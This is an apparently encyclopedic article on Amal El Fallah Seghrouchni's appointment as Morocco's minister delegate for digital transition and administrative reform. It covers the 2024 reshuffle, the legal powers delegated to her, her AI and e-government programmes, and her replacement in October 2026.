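# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni's appointment as Morocco's Minister Delegate for Digital Transition

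## Who is Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, and how was she appointed?

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a Moroccan computer scientist who specialises in artificial intelligence (AI). From October 2024 to October 2026 she was Morocco's minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform. A minister delegate runs a field of policy under a full minister or, as in her case, under the Head of Government, Morocco's prime minister. She was responsible for online public services, the digital economy and AI policy, as well as the civil service's organisation, procedures and quality of service.

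Seghrouchni took office on 23 October 2024, when King Mohammed VI received Head of Government Aziz Akhannouch and his reshuffled cabinet in the Throne Room of the Royal Palace in Rabat, Yabiladi reported in *Moroccan government reshuffle* (2024). She replaced Ghita Mezzour, who had held the post for three years. Seghrouchni's term ended on 16 October 2026, when the king appointed a new government and gave the administrative reform portfolio to Aïcha Guellaa, a lawyer, Le360 reported in *Aïcha Guellaa prend les commandes de la Réforme de l’Administration*.

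### The reshuffle of October 2024

Rumours of a reshuffle had circulated for months. The state news agency, MAP (2024), reported that on 18 October the king chaired a Council of Ministers on the 2025 budget and a series of senior appointments. At about the same time, the king moved the education minister, Chakib Benmoussa, to head the High Commission for Planning, so the cabinet needed at least one new member.

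The consultancy Menas Associates, in *Morocco’s cabinet reshuffle finally goes ahead* (2024), described the days that followed. On 22 October the upper house of parliament received instructions to start its weekly session early and keep questions short. The leaders of the three coalition parties reportedly waited together at the headquarters of one of them, Istiqlal, for a call from the palace. No call came, and nobody gave an official reason. The king summoned the new team the following evening.

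Fourteen people joined the government. According to La Vie éco's *Government : A New Dynamic in Continuity*, they were six ministers, two minister delegates and six secretaries of state, the junior rank below a minister. The two minister delegates were Seghrouchni and Karim Zidane, who took over investment. The official list from MAP, which has 31 names including Akhannouch's, fits La Vie éco's count. Menas Associates wrote that 14 minister delegates filled posts vacant since 2021, which cannot be right because the whole government had only five minister delegates, and Mezzour had held Seghrouchni's post until that week.

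The government was under pressure at the time over issues outside the digital portfolio. Kasraoui (2024), in *King Mohammed VI Receives New Ministers as Part of Government Reshuffle*, recalled the opposition's complaints about fuel prices and slow rebuilding after the 2023 Al Haouz earthquake. Medical students had been on strike, and protests over pay had spread through health and education. Menas Associates thought the reshuffle replaced a few people without changing the government's direction.

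### How a Moroccan minister comes to office

Under Article 47 of the 2011 constitution, the king appoints the Head of Government from the party that came first in the election to the lower house, which in 2021 was Akhannouch's National Rally of Independents (RNI). The Head of Government then proposes the other members of the government, and the king appoints them. The same procedure applies when a minister joins partway through a term, as Seghrouchni did.

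In practice, the Head of Government does not have a say in every post. According to The New Arab's *Morocco's King Mohammed VI reshuffles government amid growing social, political unrest* (2024), "sovereign ministries", including interior, foreign affairs and religion, work under the king's direct authority. Menas Associates counted six such posts, including defence, and all six kept their holders in October 2024. Seghrouchni's post changed hands, so it was not one of them. This cannot be inferred from her title, because Abdellatif Loudiyi, who was in charge of defence administration, was also a minister delegate to the Head of Government.

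The coalition parties divided the remaining posts among themselves, a stage that the constitution does not mention. Akhannouch's party governed with Istiqlal and the Authenticity and Modernity Party (PAM), the runners-up in 2021. The reshuffle kept the division among the three parties. According to Menas Associates, newcomers from the same parties replaced the ministers who left. The six new secretaries of state were also divided evenly. By Yabiladi's account, two came from each party, and each worked under a minister from his or her own party.

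A party proposes a candidate for its post to the Head of Government, who submits the name to the king for appointment. Nominees seem to learn of their selection late in the process. Menas Associates cited reports that party leaders contacted the nominees that October and told them to be ready to go to the palace. The first public step is the royal audience, where the new ministers swear an oath before the king.

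Seghrouchni was appointed by dahir (royal decree) no. 1.24.56, which covered the reshuffle. It appeared in the Official Bulletin of 28 October 2024, five days after the ceremony. A separate decree delegated powers to her.

### The PAM's part in the choice

The digital post was one of the PAM's. Menas Associates described Mezzour as coming from the PAM and said that the parties kept their posts, which implies that the PAM also supplied her successor. A short profile by الفاسي, *Who is Amal Fellah Seghrouchni*, calls El Fallah Seghrouchni the "PAM's Proposed Minister" in its headline.

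That profile is careless. It lists her as teaching at "Paris Nanterre 5 University", which confuses two different universities, and it would be weak evidence on its own. But it agrees with what Menas Associates reported about the coalition as a whole, and there is no competing account in which another party or the palace proposed her, so it is reasonable to accept that the PAM did.

The sources do not settle whether she belonged to the PAM. Being "from" a party can mean very little in a Moroccan cabinet. Menas Associates listed Azzedine El Midaoui, who became minister of higher education in the same reshuffle, as from the PAM, while The New Arab described him as a respected professor with no prior political experience. Fouzi Lekjaa, the minister delegate for the budget, was already in the government before the reshuffle but joined the PAM only in July 2026, when the party's national coordinator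 announced it at a meeting of its National Council, as Le360 reported in *Officiel. Fouzi Lekjaa et Yanja El Khattat rejoignent le PAM*. A minister could therefore serve in Akhannouch's government for years without belonging to the PAM or to any other party.

There is little evidence on whether Seghrouchni belonged to the PAM. The party's website carried a report by Al-Ramshi on her work as minister, *أمل الفلاح السغروشني*, but the site also runs general government news. *Morocco’s AI Trailblazer* (Faouzi, 2024), the fullest profile from the day of her appointment, lists many scientific and advisory positions but no party office. She is best described as a specialist whom the PAM named to a post in its quota. She may also have been a party member, which a membership announcement like Lekjaa's would confirm.

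### Her career before office

Seghrouchni made her career in Paris. She took a doctorate in computer science at Pierre and Marie Curie University, now part of Sorbonne University. Faouzi reports that she also holds a habilitation in artificial intelligence, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, from Sorbonne Paris Nord, which is separate from Sorbonne University. She later became a professor at Sorbonne University in the "exceptional class", the top grade for French professors, and did her research at LIP6, a computer science laboratory run by the university and the CNRS, France's national research centre. UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* lists the laboratory and her teaching post in the faculty of science and engineering.

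Her field is multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that studies how several autonomous programs act and coordinate. In a warehouse with fifty delivery robots, for example, each robot would have its own goals and a partial view of the floor. It would plan its own route, tell nearby robots where it was heading, and resolve conflicts with them under agreed rules. A central program could plan every route instead, but it would need complete information at every moment, and all fifty robots would stop if it failed. The hard part of the multi-agent design is that individually sensible plans can together cause a traffic jam, so researchers study what agents should tell each other, which should give way, and how a group can reach a workable joint plan when no agent has complete information.

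Faouzi credits her with more than 200 papers and 24 books, and with supervising 35 doctoral students. In 2020 she was a general chair of the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, the field's main conference, a job that goes to people already well known in the field.

She also held a research chair, named after the French defence and electronics group Thales, in "hybrid AI for cognitive radars" at Sorbonne University's campus in Abu Dhabi. An ordinary radar sends out pulses in a preset pattern, while a cognitive radar adjusts its next pulses based on the echoes it has just received, so that it can, for example, spend more time on a faint object that might be moving. "Hybrid" usually refers to combining methods that learn from data with explicit rules or models of the physics, partly so that engineers can check why the system did what it did.

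The part of her career closest to running a government department was in Morocco, at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University's International Center for Artificial Intelligence, or AI Movement. She was its executive president until she joined the government, and UN Global Compact describes her as its honorary president since. Under her, it became a "category 2" centre of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which means it works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of it. As minister, she told an audience that it was the first of its kind in Africa, Al-Ramshi reported. Obtaining that status takes negotiation with governments and an international agency, and that experience carries over to a ministry more readily than a theory of coordination does.

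Press profiles by Faouzi and الفاسي also list her as a member of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), which advises UNESCO and cannot bind governments. Faouzi also places her in an expert group on AI and the future of learning, which الفاسي calls UNESCO's AI expert group. Faouzi writes that the Berkeley World Business Analytics Awards nominated her as woman of the year for Africa in 2021, while الفاسي writes that she won.

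The king had also chosen her for the High Council of Education, Training and Scientific Research for 2022 to 2027, and she was an expert for the National Commission for Education, Science and Culture. Both the palace and the state's education and research institutions had therefore dealt with her by October 2024, which makes the choice easier to understand, although neither Akhannouch nor the PAM is on record explaining it. According to La Vie éco, Akhannouch said in general terms in his first media appearance after the reshuffle that he wanted political figures of stature and "sharp profiles". She fits the second description, but the magazine's examples of what the appointments signalled were a young party member, a Moroccan from the diaspora and a businessman.

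### Ghita Mezzour and her departure

Seghrouchni's predecessor, Ghita Mezzour, was also a technical researcher. According to her official biography, MAP's *Ms. Ghita Mezzour, Minister Delegate to the Head of Government*, she has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University. She had been a professor at the International University of Rabat, a visiting professor at the University of Maryland and a short-term consultant at the World Bank, and had founded the company Data in Seconds. She should not be confused with Ryad Mezzour, the industry minister, who kept his job.

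Latrech (2021), in *Ghita Mezzour Appointed Minister Delegate of Digital Transition In Morocco*, described Mezzour's research. She worked on big data, cyber security and AI, and had led projects on youth employment and cyber threats funded by the American aid agency USAID and by NATO. Her company used AI and unconventional data sources to give organisations up-to-date information for their decisions. Latrech gives the subject of her Carnegie Mellon doctorate as "Computation, Organizations and Society", while MAP gives it as engineering. When Mezzour was appointed, Al-Arab, in *مغربيتان تقودان أكثر الحقائب حيوية في الحكومة الجديدة* (2021), presented her and the energy minister, Leila Benali, as two women in charge of the new government's most vital portfolios.

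Seghrouchni and Mezzour, whom she replaced in October 2024, were both scientists with AI expertise before they took the post. Mezzour had been an associate professor with a start-up, and had used AI in her research and sold services built on it. Seghrouchni was more specialised and more senior, having spent her career on AI and run a national centre for it.

Why Mezzour left is unknown. Menas Associates attributed the exits of the health and higher education ministers to strikes in their sectors, that of the agriculture minister to reported mismanagement, and those of two Istiqlal ministers to their failure to win seats on the party's executive, but it did not explain Mezzour's. Akhannouch had given no public reason for the reshuffle when The New Arab reported on it. According to La Vie éco, he later insisted that the government had never lacked skills and that the changes were not meant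 to fill gaps.

Under Article 47, a minister can resign through the Head of Government, the Head of Government can ask the king to remove a minister, or the king can do so himself after consulting the Head of Government. Nothing Akhannouch said about the reshuffle indicates which of these happened to Mezzour. The New Arab, which credited her with leading the national digital strategy, wrote that she had "stepped down" in favour of Seghrouchni. That wording is only weak evidence that she resigned, because the same article gets the outgoing higher education minister's surname wrong, and Kasraoui, Menas Associates and Asharq Al-Awsat, in *Morocco Partially Reshuffles Government*, all wrote only that Seghrouchni replaced Mezzour.

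## What powers did the office have?

A minister delegate to Morocco's Head of Government has few powers until the Head of Government delegates some of his own, as Article 90 of the constitution allows. Decree no. 2.24.995 of 28 October 2024 delegated powers to Seghrouchni. It is nearly identical to the one Akhannouch signed for Mezzour on 13 June 2023, so the powers of the office did not change with the minister. Mezzour's decree, published in الجريدة الرسمية (the Official Bulletin) as *مرسوم رقم 2.23.530* (2023), has seven short articles.

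### What the Head of Government delegated

Article 1 delegates the powers set out in two other decrees, both dated 8 June 2023. Decree no. 2.23.404 defines the work and organisation of the administrative reform department. Decree no. 2.23.405 creates a General Directorate for Digital Transition and defines its work. The delegation doesn't list any powers itself, so the minister's remit was mostly what those two decrees gave to the department and the directorate.

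Article 2 gives the minister authority over every unit that the two decrees created, so she could give orders to the civil servants in both structures. A digital team inside the health ministry still answered to the health minister.

Article 3 concerns the telecommunications law, no. 24.96, which refers throughout to a "competent government authority". The first article of the government general secretariat's consolidated text, *القانون رقم 24.96 المتعلق بالبريد والمواصلات* (2023), defines this authority as the one responsible, on the state's behalf, for applying the rules on post, telecommunications and the digital economy. The delegation makes the minister that authority for telecommunications and the digital economy, but not for post.

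Article 4 puts her in charge of the state's supervision of the Digital Development Agency, a public body. Under Article 5, if she is away or unable to act, the Head of Government alone exercises the delegated powers. The last two articles are formalities that repeal an earlier delegation from October 2021 and make the minister responsible for carrying out the decree.

There is no separate clause on signatures, but Akhannouch delegated powers, not just permission to sign on his behalf, so the minister could take and sign decisions in these fields herself. She could not issue decrees, which remained the Head of Government's power. Under Article 90, the ministers who have to carry out a decree countersign it, as Mezzour did with the 2023 decree.

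Mezzour's powers were delegated to her by name, so Seghrouchni needed her own decree. She apparently spent her first five days in office without the delegated powers.

Akhannouch also chaired the National Committee for Digital Development, which oversaw digital policy across the government. His government approved a decree in November 2023 that created the committee to monitor the national digital strategy and made the Head of Government its chair. According to the annual report for 2024 by وزارة الانتقال الرقمي وإصلاح الإدارة, the ministry that Seghrouchni ran, the committee met at Akhannouch's offices in February and April 2024. Several ministers, business groups and outside experts attended the first meeting. A dispute between two ministries over a digital project could go to this committee, in which the minister delegate was one of several participants.

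### The two halves of the portfolio

The ministry's report for 2024 divides that year's work on administrative reform, the subject of decree no. 2.23.404, into three parts: the running of public services, their transparency, and the civil service.

The first part included reviewing how ministries are organised, improving reception at public counters, and supporting projects in the national anti-corruption strategy. It also included "deconcentration", or moving decisions from ministries in Rabat to their regional offices. In a December 2024 message quoted in the report, the king called on all ministries to speed up their plans for deconcentration and to transfer real decision-making power to the regions. Seghrouchni's department could press for those plans and follow their progress, but it depended on each ministry to give up some of its own powers.

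The department's work on transparency involved applying the law on access to information and Morocco's open government plan. For the civil service, it drafted staff rules, worked on social protection and ran joint recruitment exams for people with disabilities. It also had to help carry out an agreement on pay and conditions that the government signed with the unions in April 2024. The department was also tasked with bringing Amazigh, the Berber language that is official alongside Arabic, into public offices, telephone lines, signs and websites.

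On the digital side, the ministry helped other administrations simplify their procedures, built shared portals and assessed how far each had moved online. It also worked on digital skills and infrastructure. Its work on the digital economy covered start-ups, small firms adopting digital tools, and offshoring, in which companies in Morocco do office or technical work for clients abroad.

Much of the office's work was coordination. *Fiches de postes* (2025), a set of job descriptions from the ministry's Direction Générale de la Transition Numérique, includes one for the head of the service that tracked the national digital strategy. This official had to draw up an action plan, set up dashboards and indicators, report regularly on projects, and coordinate the organisations involved.

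The ministry also had a special fund for modernising the administration, supporting the digital transition and promoting the use of Amazigh. According to the report for 2024, the fund paid for Amazigh projects both across the administration and within single sectors. The minister could not order other ministries to act, but could help pay for their work. The ministry could also sign agreements with other ministries, public bodies and companies. It signed three when the government launched its digital strategy in September 2024, a month before Seghrouchni arrived, including one for an offshoring programme that runs until 2030.

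### An online permit, step by step

Under the Digital Morocco 2030 strategy, the "lead administration" for an online service is responsible for digitising the user's whole "journey", from the first enquiry to the final document (Ministère de la Transition Numérique et de la Réforme de l'Administration, *Maroc digital 2030*, 2024).

The minister wants the whole process of getting a permit to happen online. A baker who needs one from the local authority to open a shop, for example, might otherwise have to take a paper form, a tax certificate and a copy of her lease to the counter, and come back later for the answer.

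| Step | What the minister could do herself | Who else had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Study the procedure and find steps to cut | Send her staff to help and propose changes | The local authority, and the interior ministry above it |
| Stop asking for the lease | Argue that it is unnecessary | Whoever wrote the rule that requires it |
| Get the tax certificate without involving the baker | Offer a shared technical system | The tax administration, under the finance ministry |
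| Put the form online | Provide a page on a portal that her ministry runs | The local authority, which has to process the forms |
| Approve or refuse the permit | Nothing | The local authority |
| Track delays and use | Set indicators and publish results | The local authority, which holds the data |

She had the most influence over the portal and the indicators, and the least over the steps that took the baker the most time. If an online form still asks for a scanned tax certificate, the baker avoids a trip to the counter but still has to visit the tax office. The strategy addresses this problem with targets to simplify user journeys by 40 per cent, measured in steps, documents and trips, and to have more than half of users choose the digital version. But a ministry that builds portals cannot meet the first target alone, because other bodies' procedures require the documents.

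Law no. 55.19 on simplifying administrative procedures gave her some legal support. It covers the whole administration, and the ministry was responsible for monitoring its application, so she could tell the local authority that simplification was a legal duty. If the authority still refused, she had to persuade the interior minister or take the matter to Akhannouch. The interior ministry answered directly to the king, so a junior member of the government would probably have found it hard to pressure.

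### The agency, telecoms, cybersecurity and personal data

The Digital Development Agency was the only main digital body that the delegation put under the minister's supervision. Law no. 61.16 created it as a separate public body. An implementing decree of December 2017 provides for state supervision of the agency, and the 2023 decree passed that role to the minister. She had less authority over the agency than over her own directorate. She could steer it and check its work, but she did not run it day to day because it had its own director general and legal existence.

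In telecommunications, most of the detailed powers belong to the regulator, the National Telecommunications Regulatory Agency (ANRT), rather than to the minister. According to the introduction to the telecoms law, the state sets the sector's general direction and the "competent government authority", in this case the minister, makes sure others respect it. The ANRT settles disputes between operators over connecting their networks, and can impose the technical terms and prices. It also assigns telephone numbers, applies competition law in the sector, and can make operators revise contracts for sharing infrastructure. Operators pay 0.75 per cent of their turnover, after some deductions, directly into the ANRT's budget, so part of its income did not depend on the minister.

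She did not control licences for public networks either. An administrative committee approves the terms of each call for bids, the state consults the ANRT before choosing a winner, and the licence is issued by decree. She could prepare or argue for such a decree, but the Head of Government had to sign it. Her delegation gave her supervision of the Digital Development Agency but not of the ANRT. These limits mattered because Digital Morocco 2030 depends on wider telephone and internet coverage.

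**Cybersecurity** was under the authority of the minister delegate in charge of defence, who was Abdellatif Loudiyi when Seghrouchni took office. The decree that applies law no. 05.20 on cybersecurity (*مرسوم بتطبيق القانون رقم 05.20 المتعلق بالأمن السيبراني*, published in الجريدة الرسمية in 2021) makes the General Directorate of Information Systems Security, part of the National Defence Administration, the national authority. The minister delegate in charge of defence chairs the strategic committee that sets policy.

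The committee's 14 other members are four ministers, eight heads of military, police, intelligence and information security services, and the directors general of the ANRT and the Digital Development Agency. One ministerial seat is for "industry and the digital economy", which was a single post when the government wrote the decree. The digital economy later moved to Mezzour's office and then to Seghrouchni's, while industry stayed separate, so it is unclear from the wording which minister should take the seat. The Digital Development Agency, which Seghrouchni supervised, had a seat either way. A second committee, which handles serious cyber incidents, has no permanent member from the digital ministry, the agency or the ANRT.

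The ministry itself had to follow the directorate's rules. Every public body must sort its information systems into four classes by how much damage an attack could do, and report the top two classes to the directorate. It must also appoint a security officer and have its sensitive systems audited at least once every three years. The baker's permit portal would go through the same classification, even if the minister objected to the delay.

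**Personal data protection** also has its own enforcement authority, the CNDP, a national commission created by Law no. 09-08 of 2009. Nothing in the delegation put the CNDP under the minister. If the permit portal reused the baker's tax records, the project would have to comply with that law, and the minister could not exempt it.

### The basis for AI policy

The June 2023 decree delegating powers to Mezzour does not mention artificial intelligence, although ChatGPT had been public for more than six months by then. The minister therefore had to make AI policy under broader headings. The clearest legal basis was "the digital economy", for which Article 3 made her the competent authority. She could also use her control of the digital transition directorate and her supervision of the Digital Development Agency.

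The political basis for the office's work on AI was more explicit. The ministry's report for 2024 calls AI an integral part of Digital Morocco 2030. The strategy proposes using AI in the public and private sectors to help digitise public services, support start-ups and develop skills. The National Committee for Digital Development discussed AI's place in the strategy at its first meeting, eight months before Seghrouchni's appointment. The report also has chapters on cloud services, cybersecurity, telecoms, and the use and development of "responsible" AI.

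The delegation gave her enough power to promote AI. She could put an AI assistant on a portal her ministry ran, direct the agency towards AI projects, sign partnerships and propose legislation. An AI tool for reading hospital scans would have needed the health ministry's involvement, and one that used patients' records would also have had to comply with the data protection law. The delegation did not let her inspect AI companies, fine them or keep their products off the market. Those powers would have required a new law, which she could draft but only parliament could pass.

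## What did she do in office, and how did her term end?

Seghrouchni spent two years carrying out a digital strategy she had inherited and building her own AI programme. By the time she left, most of what the public could use was simpler paperwork, some of which predated her. The AI programme had produced a national conference, a roadmap and a first research institute. There is no sign that parliament passed a law on digital administration or AI during her term.

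| Work | When it began | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Morocco 2030 | September 2024, under Mezzour | Under way, with targets for 2030 |
| Online registration for external exam candidates | In use by December 2024 | In use |
| Three decrees on administrative deadlines | Issued January 2025, probably prepared under Mezzour | In force |
| National AI conference | July 2025 | Held |
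| National AI roadmap | Presented January 2026 | Announced, with a first institute launched |
| World Bank programme | Approved June 2026 | Funded, but not yet launched in late July |
| Bill on digital administration | In preparation by June 2026 | No sign that it passed |
| Plan for administrative transformation | No public date | Prepared, with no sign of adoption |

### The strategy she inherited

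The government launched its Digital Morocco 2030 strategy in Rabat on 25 September 2024, four weeks before Seghrouchni's appointment. According to the ministry's report for 2024, the king had already approved its contents, and his adviser André Azoulay attended the ceremony. The strategy therefore dates from Mezzour's term, although Seghrouchni listed it first among her results two years later.

It aims to put public services online faster and to expand the digital economy. The main economic target is 240,000 direct jobs by 2030. The government also wants Morocco to climb from 113th to 50th in the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, which compares countries' online services, telecoms and levels of education. The annual report for 2025 by Seghrouchni's ministry lists four targets for individual services: simplify procedures by 40 per cent, halve waiting times, get half of users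 to choose the digital version over paper, and satisfy 80 per cent of users.

The starting point of 113th is puzzling, because the ministry's report for 2025 puts Morocco 101st in 2022 and 90th in 2024 on the same index. The rank of 113th may come from the part of the index that covers only online services. The 2024 rank is a gain of 23 places from 113th, but 11 from 101st.

Neither gain can be credited to Seghrouchni, because the UN published its 2024 survey that September, when Mezzour was still in office. The survey comes out every two years, so the 2026 edition is the first that could reflect her work. The ministry ran workshops with other departments to coordinate their answers to the UN's questionnaire, and it attributes Morocco's better-than-forecast ranking to this approach (it had forecast 93rd place). If that is right, part of the rise came from better reporting rather than better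 services.

### Simpler procedures

The ministry's most concrete results came from redesigning procedures with the departments that ran them. About 170,000 people a year apply to sit the baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam, as external candidates. By the ministry's account, they used to need 18 documents and two days of trips between offices, but now they need no documents and fill in an online form in about ten minutes.

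This service was in use less than six weeks after Seghrouchni took office, so much of the design work must have taken place under Mezzour. Six people at the ministry's call centre handled 931 calls about it between 1 December 2024 and 10 January 2025.

The ministry also worked with the education ministry on first-time school registration, which covers about 600,000 children a year. Parents previously had to provide five documents but now need none, because the school system takes the information from the National Population Register. The change is in line with Law no. 55.19 on simplifying procedures, which requires public bodies to exchange data instead of asking people for documents that another office already holds.

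The ministry and the youth department reviewed ten procedures for private nurseries, including those for opening, enlarging or altering a nursery. They cut the number of documents by 44 per cent and the waiting time by 91 per cent. They then developed a platform where investors can apply for a permit and track their application, and officials can process it.

In all three cases, the number of documents fell by more than the strategy's 40 per cent target for simplification. But the figures come from the ministry, which chose which services to present. They show that large cuts were possible where another department cooperated, though they are much weaker evidence about the average Moroccan procedure.

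The government also updated the rules on how long officials may take. Three decrees of 30 January 2025, published on 10 February, revised the lists attached to law no. 55.19:

- For 311 decisions needed for investment projects, officials have at most 30 days to reply.
- For 317 decisions, they may extend the normal deadline to obtain a technical opinion or hold a public inquiry.
- For 78 decisions, silence after the deadline counts as approval.

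The last list is by far the shortest, but it gives applicants the most power because an office can no longer block a request by ignoring it. The decrees amended lists from 2022, and their numbers, 2.24.522 to 2.24.524, are well below that of the October 2024 decree that delegated powers to Seghrouchni, no. 2.24.995. This suggests that officials had registered the drafts before she arrived, so she probably did not start the decrees, though she saw them through.

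### The AI conference and the roadmap

Seghrouchni's largest additions to what she inherited were in AI. Her ministry organised a national AI conference in July 2025. The participants recommended using AI to improve public services and manage vital resources, building data centres with high computing power, and producing AI systems for export instead of only importing them, according to Ahdath.info's *السغروشني تكشف تفاصيل مشروع قانون الإدارة الرقمية* (2026). That article summarises her June 2026 written answer to Brahim Aaba, a member of parliament. Her answer is the most detailed account of her AI work near the end of her term.

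The ministry turned the recommendations into a roadmap called "AI made in Morocco", which it presented on 12 January 2026 at a national AI day. The plan relies on the Jazari Institutes, a network of regional research and innovation centres. They are meant to support technology start-ups, encourage small and medium-sized firms to go digital, and train specialists who will stay in Morocco. On the same day the ministry launched a central institute, Jazari Root, to coordinate the regional ones.

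It is hard to tell how much of this existed by October 2026. In June, Seghrouchni described the regional institutes as launched, but the published summary of her answer gives no figures for their staff, budgets or research. At the October handover, she took credit for preparing the roadmap, which is a more modest claim than having carried it out.

In June 2026, the ministry was also still setting up a general directorate for AI and emerging technologies, which would draft and carry out policy and give AI a permanent team of civil servants. Without it, the work might have depended heavily on the minister's own interest in AI, because her delegated powers did not mention it.

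In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York, the ministry and the UN Development Programme launched "Digital for Sustainable Development" (D4SD), a hub for AI and data science. They want it to become a regional centre for digital projects and for sharing expertise.

The ministry trained far fewer people than it eventually hoped to reach. From 20 to 24 October 2025, 740 children attended its first courses in digital skills and AI at youth centres in all 12 regions. A second programme, with the Royal Moroccan Football Federation, aims to train about 200,000 young people aged 8 to 18. It was due to begin with pilot projects in the federation's training centres and clubs.

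During Ramadan 2026, the ministry ran RamadanIA, a hackathon in which teams built AI tools for local problems. It received 4,000 applications and accepted 358 participants in 94 teams, 13 of which received further support afterwards. The applications are good evidence of interest, but the event's lasting value depends on what those 13 teams produced.

Seghrouchni also cited the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, an outside measure in which Morocco rose 14 places, to 87th in the world and eighth in the Middle East and North Africa. Unlike the 2024 UN ranking, this index covers a period when she was in office. However, it rates how prepared governments are to use AI, so a country can rise without offering its citizens any AI services.

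### World Bank money and unfinished laws

On 12 June 2026 the World Bank's board approved $250 million for the Morocco Digital Transformation Acceleration Program, alongside a separate programme on climate, disaster and cyber risks, so some headlines gave a total of $650 million. The $250 million supports Digital Morocco 2030 and is meant to speed up the spread and use of online public services, according to the World Bank's *Two New Programs to Advance Morocco's Digital Transformation and Climate Resilience* (2026).

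The digital programme runs for five years and also covers the digitisation of private companies. Seghrouchni met the bank's regional vice president, Ousmane Dione, in Rabat on 22 July to discuss it. Afeznaoui (2026) reported in *Morocco to Launch $250 Million World Bank-Backed Digital Transformation Program* that by then the two sides had signed the agreement and settled on a framework based on measurable results. Under such a framework, the bank usually releases money as the country meets agreed goals. The programme had not started when they met, and Seghrouchni left less than three months later, so her successors will decide how to use nearly all of the funding she secured.

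She had less success with legislation. In June 2026 her ministry was still drafting a bill on digital administration. The bill included provisions on AI use and took account of personal data protection and information security.

In July, Seghrouchni discussed a digital resilience bill known as "X.0", which may be the same text or a related one. She said that it was struggling to pass because it bothered a lot of people, and that she was fighting for it, according to Le360's *Souveraineté numérique*, a summary of an article in the daily Les Inspirations Éco. The bill would require organisations to build security and privacy into their projects from the start.

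In the published account, Seghrouchni did not name the opponents. Such a requirement would create work for any ministry or company with its own systems, so either could have resisted it. She could not overrule other ministers, and the election was two months away. When she listed her results in October, the press reported no new law among them.

The government did approve one digital bill that summer, no. 52.26 on digital health. Mountassir (2026) explained in *Santé numérique* that it would create a shared medical record, a single health identifier for each patient, a national platform and a dedicated agency. It also sets out patients' rights and penalties. But government approval only allows a bill to go to parliament, and this one covered only health, which was not Seghrouchni's sector.

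### Administrative reform

Administrative reform, the other half of her portfolio, drew less public attention than AI but took up more space in the ministry's annual reports. It fills 21 pages of the report for 2024 and 26 of the report for 2025, while the chapter on AI grew from 4 pages to 14. Page counts measure effort only roughly, but they suggest that the ministry expanded its work on AI without reducing its older work on administrative reform.

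Much of that work continued from year to year. The 2025 report covers the same three main areas as the 2024 report and adds a chapter on "public innovation", which includes a programme for the pension system. Most of these reforms are slow changes to rules and habits, without a result comparable to an exam form that used to take two days and now takes ten minutes. In October 2025 the king told parliament that local development required a real change in attitudes and working methods, and a culture of results.

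Seghrouchni's main new document in this field was a national plan for administrative transformation. Hespress's *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported from the handover that the plan aimed to improve public services, simplify procedures, make the administration more transparent, develop civil servants' skills and move decisions to the regions. She said she had prepared the plan, but there is no public sign that the government adopted it or gave it a budget. Most of its aims were already in the ministry's earlier programmes.

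In early October 2026, the National Union for Administrative Reform, part of the Moroccan Workers' Union (UMT), called on the incoming government to prioritise digital transformation and administrative reform. It asked for faster modernisation of public services, more investment in AI, and better training and working conditions for public employees, according to *Moroccan Union Urges Mansouri's Government to Prioritize Digital Reform* (Zouiten, 2026). Unions routinely present demands to new governments, so the appeal is not a verdict on Seghrouchni. It does show that an organisation of public employees shared her enthusiasm for AI and thought the administration still needed substantial improvement.

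### The election and the new ministry

The PAM won the most seats in the election of 23 September 2026. Six days later the king appointed Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri as Head of Government, the first woman to hold the office. She formed a coalition of the PAM, Istiqlal, the Socialist Union of Popular Forces and the Party of Progress and Socialism. Together they had 207 seats, nine more than a majority required, according to Anadolu's *حكومة المنصوري* (2026). Akhannouch's party, the RNI, was no longer in government.

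The king appointed the new cabinet on 16 October, and Seghrouchni was not in it. Her post became a full Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Transformation and Administrative Reform under Ahmed Rahhou, previously head of the Competition Council. Aïcha Guellaa became minister delegate for administrative reform. Alyaoum24's *الملك محمد السادس يترأس مراسم تعيين أعضاء الحكومة الجديدة* (2026) lists her as a delegate to Rahhou, whereas Seghrouchni had been a delegate to the Head of Government.

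The change put AI in the name of a Moroccan ministry and gave the field a full minister to represent it. Anadolu cautioned that the new title would not necessarily change policy at once, since that depends on the ministry's powers, resources and ability to coordinate with other departments.

Seghrouchni handed over to Rahhou in Rabat on 19 October. She cited the digital strategy, the administrative plan, the AI conference and the roadmap, which she said would help Morocco move from consuming technology to producing it. Rahhou described a similar programme. He wanted digital tools to improve public services and reduce bribery, and a digital industry that creates jobs. Hespress reported that he also raised a concern about securing energy and infrastructure for that industry.

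Nobody appears to have explained publicly why Seghrouchni did not stay. The party that had put her forward in 2024 won the election, so electoral defeat cannot be the reason. El Mansouri's government also kept Azzedine El Midaoui, the professor who had become higher education minister in the same reshuffle as Seghrouchni, so being an academic did not rule a minister out. Her post went to Rahhou, who was not a career politician either. His age and background drew criticism, and Le360's *Ahmed Rahhou au ministère de l’IA* describes him as the only new minister with a technocratic profile. El Mansouri may have wanted someone with experience running large organisations, but that is a guess. The press has not reported what Seghrouchni has done since the handover.

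Reports of a dispute between her successors appeared within weeks. In November the daily Assabah, citing unnamed sources, wrote that Rahhou wanted to limit Guellaa to digitising the administration. According to Le360's *Rahhou vs Guellaa*, the sources argued that Guellaa's mandate also covered simplifying procedures, improving services and introducing new management methods. Several ministry officials reportedly complained that Rahhou treated her as a senior civil servant under his orders, not as a member of the government.

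These claims need caution because the published account includes no reply from Rahhou, and the sources' arguments all favour Guellaa. The disagreement is still plausible, because simplifying a procedure and putting it online are often the same work, as in the school registration project. Seghrouchni had held both halves of the portfolio, so she never had to settle the boundary between them.

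## How was an AI researcher in the post received?

Journalists who introduced Seghrouchni in October 2024 were impressed by her research record but quoted nobody else's opinion of her. No university, technology company, opposition party or union is known to have commented on her appointment that autumn. This is weak evidence that none did, because most of the known reports are short and in English, and supporters or critics may have said more in Arabic or French.

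### The first profiles

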